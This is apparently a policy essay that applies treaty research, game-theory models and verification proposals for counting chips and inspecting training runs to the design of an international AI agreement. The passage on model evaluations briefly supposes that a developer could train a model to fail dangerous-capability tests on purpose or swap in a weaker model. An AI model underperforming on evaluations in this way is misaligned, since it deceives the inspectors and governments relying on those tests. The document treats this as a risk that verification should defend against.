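Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) address this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to what they call the "managerial" school, scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. This school blamed most violations on unclear texts, a lack of money or skill, and unexpected events. It recommended technical help, openness and better ways to settle disputes, and thought penalties mostly useless.

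Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but suspect that states mostly sign treaties they can easily keep. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who supported cuts to music education. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and finds about equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

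They therefore propose judging a treaty by its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deep treaty gives its members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger penalties. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. A country that breaks an agreement to cut tariffs gains at first, then loses when the other retaliates by raising its own. The agreement holds only if the loss is at least as large as the gain.

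In this example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only two periods of retaliation to support it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even a threat never to cooperate again cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on assumptions, including that each country values a gain in the next period at 95 percent of the same gain now. A less patient country would care less about retaliation and keep only a shallower treaty.

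The ozone treaty gives both sides some support. When Russia could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline, the other members mostly treated this as a problem to solve, as the managerial school would advise, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories. But the members also restricted Russia's CFC exports until it complied, and the treaty had included trade measures against non-members from the start.

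Counting kept promises would be just as misleading for AI, because a developer can keep many of the promises made so far without changing what it does.

### What treaties achieve on average

To find out whether a treaty worked, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it. They cannot just compare members with non-members, because states already inclined to comply are more likely to join. The 2005 article *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* adds that a treaty can both attract such states and constrain them once they are in. Evidence that willing states joined therefore does not prove that the treaty had no effect.

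Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest study of treaty effects in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, according to Hoffman's own account, Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. When they combined the results by field, only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average.

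In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman compared treaties outside trade and finance with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. They conclude that, except in trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". This is a bad sign for AI agreements, which so far offer some transparency but no international penalties.

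This conclusion is weaker because many of the evaluations in the study dealt poorly with the fact that the states joining a treaty are often already willing to do what it requires. In an earlier plan for the project, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) expected to find no randomised trials, since researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random. They planned instead to rate each evaluation's risk of bias, which helps readers identify weak evidence but does not remove the bias.

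Willing members can make a treaty look better than it is, but the bias can also run the other way. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that some repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then carry on as before, which would make those treaties look worse. The treaty with the most harmful estimated effects was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the evaluations associated with more child labour. Nearly every country has ratified it, so there are hardly any non-members for comparison, and the evaluations are weak evidence that the convention itself increased child labour.

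Environmental treaties had no measurable effect as a group, but this average can hide successes, because the group ranges from a ban on a few chemicals to a promise to report on forests. To combine such different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic depends on a study's precision as well as the size of the effect, so it is a poor guide to how much good a treaty did. The finding on enforcement is only a correlation, and states may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

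Treaties negotiated by larger groups of states tended to achieve less, perhaps because each additional state wants something removed from the text. Treaties' effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller after ratification and absent after the treaty came into force. If that is right, the negotiations themselves change some behaviour, and even an AI declaration without legal force might do some good.

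Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) studied a single treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and dealt more directly with the problem that states already willing to comply are more likely to join. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

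Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year from its observable characteristics. They then matched country-years that were similar on this estimate and other variables, but in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

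Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its intentions, so two countries with very different intentions may look alike in the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There are also few cases to study, and historians disagree about when some weapons programmes began and ended. CSIS calls the result strong evidence if the hidden differences are modest, but doubts that statistics alone can ever settle the question.

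The NPT result is consistent with the broader study, because a treaty can succeed in a field where most fail. Unlike most security treaties, the NPT is backed by inspectors who check its members' nuclear material and by some powerful states that have been willing to sanction violators or threaten them with force.

### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

Governments that want a deep treaty with many members can start with many members and try to strengthen the commitments, or start with strong commitments and try to add members. The climate convention took the first approach. Almost every country joined, but each stronger commitment then needed the consent of states that had joined because the convention required little of them. The European Union took the second. It began with six countries that shared control of their coal and steel in the 1950s, and later admitted more than twenty others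 on condition that they adopted the existing rules.

An agreement that starts with many members can fail badly. Downs and colleagues, quoted by Bernauer and colleagues, describe a plan to protect the Mediterranean whose members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping waste. Pollution then increased. If an agreement starts with only a few members, the states that cause most of the problem may never join.

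An agreement may be able to have both broad membership and deep commitments. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows with a bargaining model that the conflict between them comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can have different obligations, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others do. The Montreal Protocol took this approach by giving developing countries a ten-year delay.

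Bernauer and colleagues examined how the terms of more than 200 global environmental treaties affected membership. As expected, treaties with specific obligations attracted fewer members. But monitoring and enforcement did not significantly reduce membership, and treaties that offered money or technical help attracted more members. Governments might therefore keep inspections in a treaty and win over reluctant states with assistance. However, the sample includes only treaties that governments managed to conclude, so it omits any negotiations that failed because of a demand for inspections. Such a failure is a serious possibility for AI.

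The order of negotiations may also matter. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states reach shallower first trade agreements because their interests differ more, but expect this effect to disappear in follow-up agreements.

Members' share of the problem can also be a better measure of breadth than the number of members. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so it started with few members but covered most of the problem. An AI treaty between the United States and China alone would cover more frontier development than a declaration by 100 other countries. The declaration that nine states signed in Paris in November 2026 is narrow by this measure, as well as shallow, because neither the United States nor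 China signed it.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Frontier AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 large companies. All of them depend on advanced chips, and many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield warns that this advantage would shrink if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computing power or to spread training over many small sites.

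The chips could also serve as the trade measure in an AI treaty. Belfield proposes allowing only countries with certified safety rules to import the most advanced ones. His plan would build on existing American export controls, which are a practical starting point but also a political problem. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and British co-leads, describes such controls as an attempt to gain strategic advantage that leaves less room for cooperation. China would be joining a system that its main rival first designed to hold it back, whereas CFC producers faced one trade rule that their own governments had negotiated together.

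That rivalry is probably the largest difference from the ozone case. No government thought that giving up CFCs could make it lose a war. In the tariff model, cooperation depends on both sides caring about future retaliation. A government that expected AI to give it a lasting lead would have little reason to fear retaliation, because it would already have won by then. Governments cooperate on weapons that frighten them, as the NPT shows, so rivalry does not rule out a deep AI treaty. But such a treaty would need strong verification and penalties, which governments have been least willing to accept.

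AI has no good equivalent of the substitutes that replaced CFCs. A refrigerator works as well without CFCs, so consumers gave up almost nothing. With AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one that makes it useful. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help people repair them or exploit them. For a few narrow dangers, developers can come closer to a substitute. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons leave most of a model's value intact, which is one reason a first agreement might start with such weapons. Nobody yet has a comparable fix for loss of control.

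Ozone negotiators also had an agreed measure of the damage. Anyone with the right instrument could check the thickness of the ozone layer, and by 1988 scientists agreed on why it was thinning. AI has scientific panels like those that advised the ozone talks, but its measurements are much weaker. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that scientists first ask what result would convince governments to act, such as a controlled trial in which amateurs make a pathogen with a model's help, and then design practical tests that come close to it. A clear result of that kind could help an AI treaty in some of the ways the 1988 panel helped the ozone treaty.

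Poorer countries will want something in return for joining. The ozone fund paid for a change whose cost each country could estimate in advance. Existing AI agreements have no comparable fund, and many governments ask for wider access to AI itself, which could spread the abilities a safety treaty is meant to contain. A treaty could still offer supervised access to tested models and computing power. Belfield proposes an international agency that would share benefits as well as monitor safeguards.

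Like the ozone treaty of 1987, an AI treaty would also need a way to tighten its limits without starting again, but its members would have to use it far more often. A CFC molecule does the same damage whatever year it is made, whereas a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker every year as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, one draft treaty would have its members review the limit at least once a year, while some researchers think it needs revising every couple of months. The ozone treaty's members took almost three years to agree on their first tightening, and diplomats considered that fast. An AI treaty would probably have to let a technical body change the limit between meetings, so states would have to accept limits they had not yet seen.

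## Why states join an agreement and how they can check one another

A government will accept limits of this kind only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside it. It will also want to know whether the other members are cheating. Economists have studied the incentive to join mainly for environmental treaties, and AI researchers have recently begun working on how to detect cheating.

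### A pact among ten countries

The economist Scott Barrett (1998) used a simple model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* to explain why some treaties attract nearly every country and others only a few. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each can adopt a safeguard that costs it 10 and gives a benefit of 3 to every country, itself included. If all ten adopt it, each gains 30 − 10 = 20, for a total of 200. But however many others adopt the safeguard, a country that adopts it pays 10 and gets back only 3 from its own action, a loss of 7. Each country therefore prefers not to adopt it and to benefit from the safeguards of others.

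A treaty lets a group decide together. The safeguard is worthwhile only for a group of at least four, since four members gain 4 × 3 − 10 = 2 each, while three would lose 1 each. A pact of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three have no reason to continue, and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0. A fifth country would get 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 by joining, but it already gets 12 as an outsider, so six countries stay out. The members gain 8 between them and the outsiders 72, for a total of 80, compared with 200 if all ten countries joined.

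The stable number of members in this model is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, here 10/3, which gives four. In this model, countries cooperate most fully when they have the least to gain from it. If the benefit were 1.1 instead of 3, the pact would need all ten countries and all ten would join, but their total gain would be only 10. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that the founding studies in this field also found little cooperation, with typically only two or three countries joining unless they have some extra incentive.

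A penalty on countries that stay out can provide that incentive. Joining leaves a country 7 worse off on balance, so any penalty above 7 makes joining the better choice, and all ten countries join. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked this way.

The members must also be willing to impose the penalty. A threat to abandon the whole treaty whenever one country cheats is hard to believe if the treaty has many members, because carrying it out would hurt them all. The threat of a ban on exporting advanced chips to non-members, like the one Belfield proposes, is easier to believe because the United States already restricts such exports for its own reasons.

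Barrett concludes that getting countries to join is harder than getting members to comply. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave like an outsider, so a penalty that keeps countries from leaving will also keep them from cheating. But his model assumes that every country can see what the others do. This is roughly true of large factories making CFCs, but much less true of computers training an AI model.

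### A race and a shared disaster

In Barrett's model, a country that stays out of an agreement saves money but does not overtake anyone. A country that stays out of an AI agreement might gain a lasting lead over its rivals, but it might also cause a disaster that strikes every country, including itself. The possible lead makes an agreement less likely, and the possible disaster makes it more likely.

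Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to race to build AI that matches humans across the board. If both hold back, they get 5 points each. If only one races, it gets 8 and its rival gets 0, and if both race, they get 1 each. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust does not help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the lone racer only 3, because the winner would also face serious dangers from its own AI. Each country then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If a joint race still gives them 1 each, holding back is the better choice for any country that sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too. Such countries mostly need reassurance that their rival is holding back, which inspections can provide.

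The two cases differ in how dangerous winning is. Suppose winning alone is worth 8 but may cause a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing. Racing against a rival that holds back is then a mistake only if the chance of disaster exceeds 37.5 percent. If the winner counts the disaster as a loss of 100, a chance of about 3 percent is enough to make racing a mistake.

Much of the dispute over AI agreements depends on these assumptions. Supporters of a halt assume that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, while governments that want to stay ahead assume that the leader can control what it builds and will profit from it. Supporters of gradual standards can often avoid taking a side, because a country loses little by following an undemanding rule while a rival breaks it. This stops being true once the rules are strict enough to slow a country down.

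*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an agreement is more stable when being the first to break it does less to improve a country's chance of winning the race. The speed of detection therefore matters a great deal, because a country caught within a week has gained little, while one caught after a year may already be far ahead.

Now suppose the ten countries face a shared disaster that will cost each of them 50 unless at least eight adopt the safeguard, which still costs 10 and has no other benefit. Once seven have adopted it, the eighth will pay 10 to avoid losing 50. In his work on climate treaties, Barrett writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". The countries still have to coordinate, because none will adopt it if it expects fewer than seven others to do so.

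This solution fails if nobody knows how many countries must act. Suppose every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each country that adopts the safeguard then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That is worth 50 to the group but only 5 to the country itself, less than the 10 it gives up to adopt the safeguard. So nobody adopts it, although all ten would be better off if everyone did. A selfish country would adopt the safeguard without knowing how many must act only if the disaster were much worse, with each country losing more than 100.

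### Experiments with an uncertain danger point

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea in a game played for money. Players were almost certain to cooperate when they knew how much they had to contribute to avoid a disaster, even if they did not know how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to contribute.

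*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, designed to find how much uncertainty makes cooperation break down. Each player in a group of ten could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few, everyone lost €15. When the group needed exactly 150 chips, a fair share cost each player €6, and 80 percent of groups succeeded. When the number could be anything from 145 to 155, 40 percent succeeded, and when it could be anything from 140 to 160, none did. With only ten groups in each condition, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 80 percent and none is large.

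Those figures come from *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), which then tested whether a warning could help groups that had started out unsure of the danger point. In the experiment, 240 people played in groups of six, each starting with $40. Over ten rounds, the players decided how much to pay into a common fund, and if the fund ended below the danger point, they lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew from the start that the danger point was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a more precise estimate halfway through.

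| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions. It also seems to have saved more groups, but with ten groups per condition, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only 20 percent of groups paid the $132 (just $22 per member) that would have made them completely safe.

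AI negotiators face far more uncertainty than these players did. The widest range in the 2014 experiment ran from 100 to 200, a factor of two. The strict limits that researchers have proposed for AI training run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Some of these researchers are more cautious than others, but none can say at what point training becomes dangerous.

The experiments therefore suggest that warning governments how terrible an AI catastrophe would be may do little to make them cooperate, even if they believe the warnings. Evidence about where the danger lies should help more, but it may have to be very precise. This is a reason to fund better tests of dangerous abilities.

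There are also reasons to be cautious about applying this result. Players in a laboratory do not face extinction, and in the ten-country example a large enough loss makes cooperation worthwhile despite the uncertainty. The players were also more generous than theory predicts. Groups that never learned the danger point paid $101 on average, while purely selfish players would have paid about $11. Hurlstone and colleagues add that people contribute more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none, so a vague warning may still produce some effort. They also cite an experiment in which an intermediate target, halfway through the game, modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final one, which gives some support to agreements that proceed in stages.

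AI also differs from these games, in which generous players could make up for selfish ones because only the group's total mattered. One reckless AI developer might cause the disaster however careful the others were, so each state would need to know what every other state was doing.

### What states would declare and inspect

Checking would begin with a list of the chips each state has. The most detailed plan for one is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. It would register the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days, and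 give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

**New chips** are fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the special memory the processors need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that inspectors could already track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They considered only whether this is technically possible, not the legal and political obstacles.

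**Data centres** can also be inspected with existing methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site visits as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing, which would combine surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

**Training runs** are harder to check, because inspectors must find out what the chips are doing without learning commercial or military secrets. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a coded query to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared run to see whether they get the same result, or measure a data centre's power use and network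 traffic.

Much of this equipment still needs development, and each side may suspect the other of tampering with the measuring devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster that does not depend on a processor both sides trust. The records would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors would have to interpret them. Until such tools are ready, the MIRI draft would give inspectors constant physical access to the chips. If inspectors still could not tell what a facility was doing, they could switch off its power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a reliable last resort.

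**Model evaluations** give the least certainty. As Anthropic found with its biology tests, a model can pass a test of dangerous ability without clearly being dangerous. A rival government would also worry that a developer had trained its model to fail the test on purpose, or had submitted a weaker model than the one it was using. Inspectors could guard against a swap by taking copies of the model during a monitored training run, and the MIRI draft would allow them to request such copies.

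A treaty might also restrict **research**, because better methods let developers build the same model with fewer chips. States would then need to check compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to do this, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher warns that some may turn out to be undesirable. Inspectors probably could not reliably detect a new idea that a few people had shared only in conversation.

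### What a state could hide

All these checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, and hidden chips are the problem most likely to defeat an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals focused more on watching declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold about 15 percent of all the chips, though it searched only for large facilities.

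Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 or more H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs an unusually large cooling plant for its size. One automated classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Only this study supports the 10-megawatt threshold. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities, and a government could hide a larger one by disguising it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

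How much this matters depends on the limit a treaty sets. The times below show how long a hidden cluster would need to reach the lowest and highest proposed limits. They assume that its H100s run at full speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, so real training runs would take longer.

| Hidden cluster | What might reveal it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
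| 100 H100s | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | A large cooling plant and a steady 10-megawatt load | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | The same signs on ten times the scale | 3 hours | 4 months |

Inspectors could probably enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP today, because anyone breaking it would need either a very large facility or several years. They could not be confident of enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP unless they found nearly all the existing chips when the treaty began, so the draft's rules on small clusters and whistleblowers make sense.

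The higher limit would not stay enforceable for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and a cluster that satellites cannot detect could then train it in days. Governments would have to either restrict research, as the MIRI draft proposes, or accept that they could verify the agreement only for a few years.

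### Three proposed agreements

Scholefield and colleagues' conditional AI safety treaty, Belfield's international agency and the MIRI draft are progressively stricter about countries that might cheat and developers that might fail.

| | Conditional safety treaty | Agency modelled on the IAEA | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a compute threshold | Frontier-scale training, with 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point | Training above 10²² FLOP, or owning more than 16 connected H100s |
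| Limits | Audits of models, security and governance | National rules on risk assessment, security and testing, which the agency certifies | Inspectors must approve training above 10²² FLOP; none allowed above 10²⁴ |
| Enforcement | National safety institutes can pause development | Countries without certified rules cannot import advanced chips | Export controls and sanctions, then direct disruption of a project |
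| Way out | A pause depends on the risks being unacceptable | A country that gave up certified rules would lose its chip imports | Limits end when researchers can build superintelligence safely |

**The conditional treaty** requires the least of states that have not yet agreed on how dangerous AI is. The main objection is that auditors cannot reliably recognise an unacceptable risk, because the science of evaluations is still immature. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the treaty would also cover information security and company governance, which auditors can already check, and that its tests could improve as the science does. This reply works well for theft and carelessness but less well for loss of control, where an auditor with doubtful evidence would have to stop a project worth billions of dollars and persuade its government to accept the decision.

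**The IAEA model** is based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Belfield proposes building a similar agency for AI in five steps: run the first evaluations of frontier models, develop the network of national testing institutes, agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor whether countries follow them, and then try out inspections of data centres. A parallel agreement on chips would begin with a registry, followed by random audits.

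The usual objection is that this would take too long. Belfield expects that building such institutions may take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy. He replies that each step is modest and creates pressure for the next, and that governments have already taken the first ones. They have completed something like the first two steps, but the summits have not produced the safeguards he hoped for. His plan includes the kind of penalty needed in Barrett's model. A country that wants advanced AI needs the chips, so losing access to them could easily be worse for it than following the rules, though the penalty would not work on a country that could make its own.

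The MIRI draft assumes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so it aims to prevent anyone from getting close to building one. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. Any training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Companies could keep running existing models, and regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The chief technical official could tighten the limits by lowering a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

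Most critics would object that governments will not give up so much for a danger that many people doubt. The limit is lower than the computing used to train models that were already public in 2025, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the sacrifice and that leaders who understood the risk would act. They are asking governments to treat the disaster in the two-country race as a loss so large that even a small chance of it makes racing a mistake. This argument will not persuade a government that puts the chance close to zero.

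Another objection is that monitoring chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. This argument works only if someone could control a superintelligence, which MIRI's researchers doubt, but it may appeal to people who fear dictatorship more than extinction.

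The draft also includes a staged path for governments that are not ready for a halt. They would begin with measures that build confidence and make their AI work more transparent, then add stricter obligations as political support grew. This approach is incremental but still leads to a halt, and its early stages could look much like Belfield's. The two plans differ more in how much time they allow. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and secret facilities may appear if governments wait, so if the staged path took as long as the nuclear one, the halt would probably come too late to be verified.

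### How an agreement would end

States will be more willing to join an agreement if they know how to leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight comparable sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Most instead explain how a single dissatisfied country can withdraw. The START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed either side to leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

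An AI agreement would need criteria for success too, since its members would give up large benefits for as long as it lasted. The MIRI draft suggests several, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These are the right things to assess, but governments could argue for years about whether anyone had met the criteria. A fixed end date would be much easier to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A lack of accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the restricted models might be harmless even if stronger ones were not.

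Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Unlike the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which also began with study, this agreement would impose restrictions from the start. However, a limit on computing alone would slow AI development without stopping it. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, after five years a developer could do with the permitted computing what would have taken about 240 times as much at the beginning.

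Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members would have time to respond.

Four months would offer much less protection against a member that already had the chips, because it could leave and start training immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their draft, which lets countries keep their chips under supervision so that people can go on using today's AI. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

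## How alarm changes opinion and policy

Limits this strict would require large sacrifices from governments, and few would consider them unless something had frightened them first. A warning or an accident can do that, but the response can stall before any developer changes what it does. People have to notice the event, politicians have to put it on their agenda, and enough of them have to agree on a measure.

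### Shocks and the policy agenda

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event, such as an oil spill, that draws attention to a danger. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), limits the term to rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. This excludes gradual changes such as a slow rise in temperature. Because the public learns of a focusing event so quickly, officials have little chance to play the problem down first.

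Attention alone rarely produces a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, a moment he called a policy window. Advocates need a proposal ready before the window opens. The US Congress, for example, had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months, drawing on bills its members already knew.

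Opportunities to change policy end because people lose interest. The economist Anthony Downs (not the Downs who studied treaties) described the pattern in a 1972 article on the environment. The public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution, then learns how much money and sacrifice the solution would take, and turns to something else. Downs added that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive it. An alarmed government may therefore do more lasting good by founding an inspectorate than by making a bold promise.

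### The Chernobyl conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted nothing for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In May the leaders of the G7 asked for a treaty requiring states to report such accidents. Experts from 62 countries drafted two treaties in four weeks that summer, and members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted both on 26 September. One requires states to notify others of an accident and came into force the next month. The other, on emergency assistance, came into force in February 1987.

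The drafters finished within five months of the accident, partly because the agency had already published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The treaties also require very little. A state must report an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, but it may choose whether to report one involving nuclear weapons, and neither treaty sets rules for building or running a reactor. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

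The closest AI equivalent would be the common system for reporting incidents that Bengio, Altman and Amodei all requested at the Security Council. Governments could probably agree on one quickly after a serious accident, since the state laws and the EU code already contain wording they could borrow. Chernobyl gives less reason to expect binding limits on training soon after an accident.

### What frightening messages do to people

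A fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat in order to change what people believe or do. Health campaigners have used fear appeals for decades, so most of the evidence concerns smoking, vaccination and similar subjects. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages against heavy drinking, explains the best-known theory of how people react. According to this theory, people may deal with the danger by doing what the message recommends, or deal with their fear by resisting the message. They are more likely to follow the recommendation if they believe they can avert the threat.

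In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published *Appealing to Fear*, the largest meta-analysis of research on fear appeals. They combined 248 samples, totalling about 27,000 people, and compared those who saw a fear appeal with those who saw a milder message or none. Fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

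The effect of fear appeals was twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective about the threat (0.43 standard deviations, against 0.21 without such a statement). Fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, like getting a vaccination, than for repeated ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of audience or message for which fear appeals backfired on average.

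Individual campaigns sometimes backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a paper on vaccination, describes a study in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some psychologists think fear appeals work only in very rare cases because frightened people become defensive.

This disagreement arises partly because researchers measure different outcomes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people then got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

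An experiment on climate change found a similar gap between talk and effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions against a control group. The data cover 59,508 people in 63 countries, who took part between July 2022 and July 2023 (*The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*). In one intervention, people read facts about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style common in the news. All participants then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a post on climate change. Finally, they could do a dull number-sorting task, and the researchers would pay for a tree for each page they completed.

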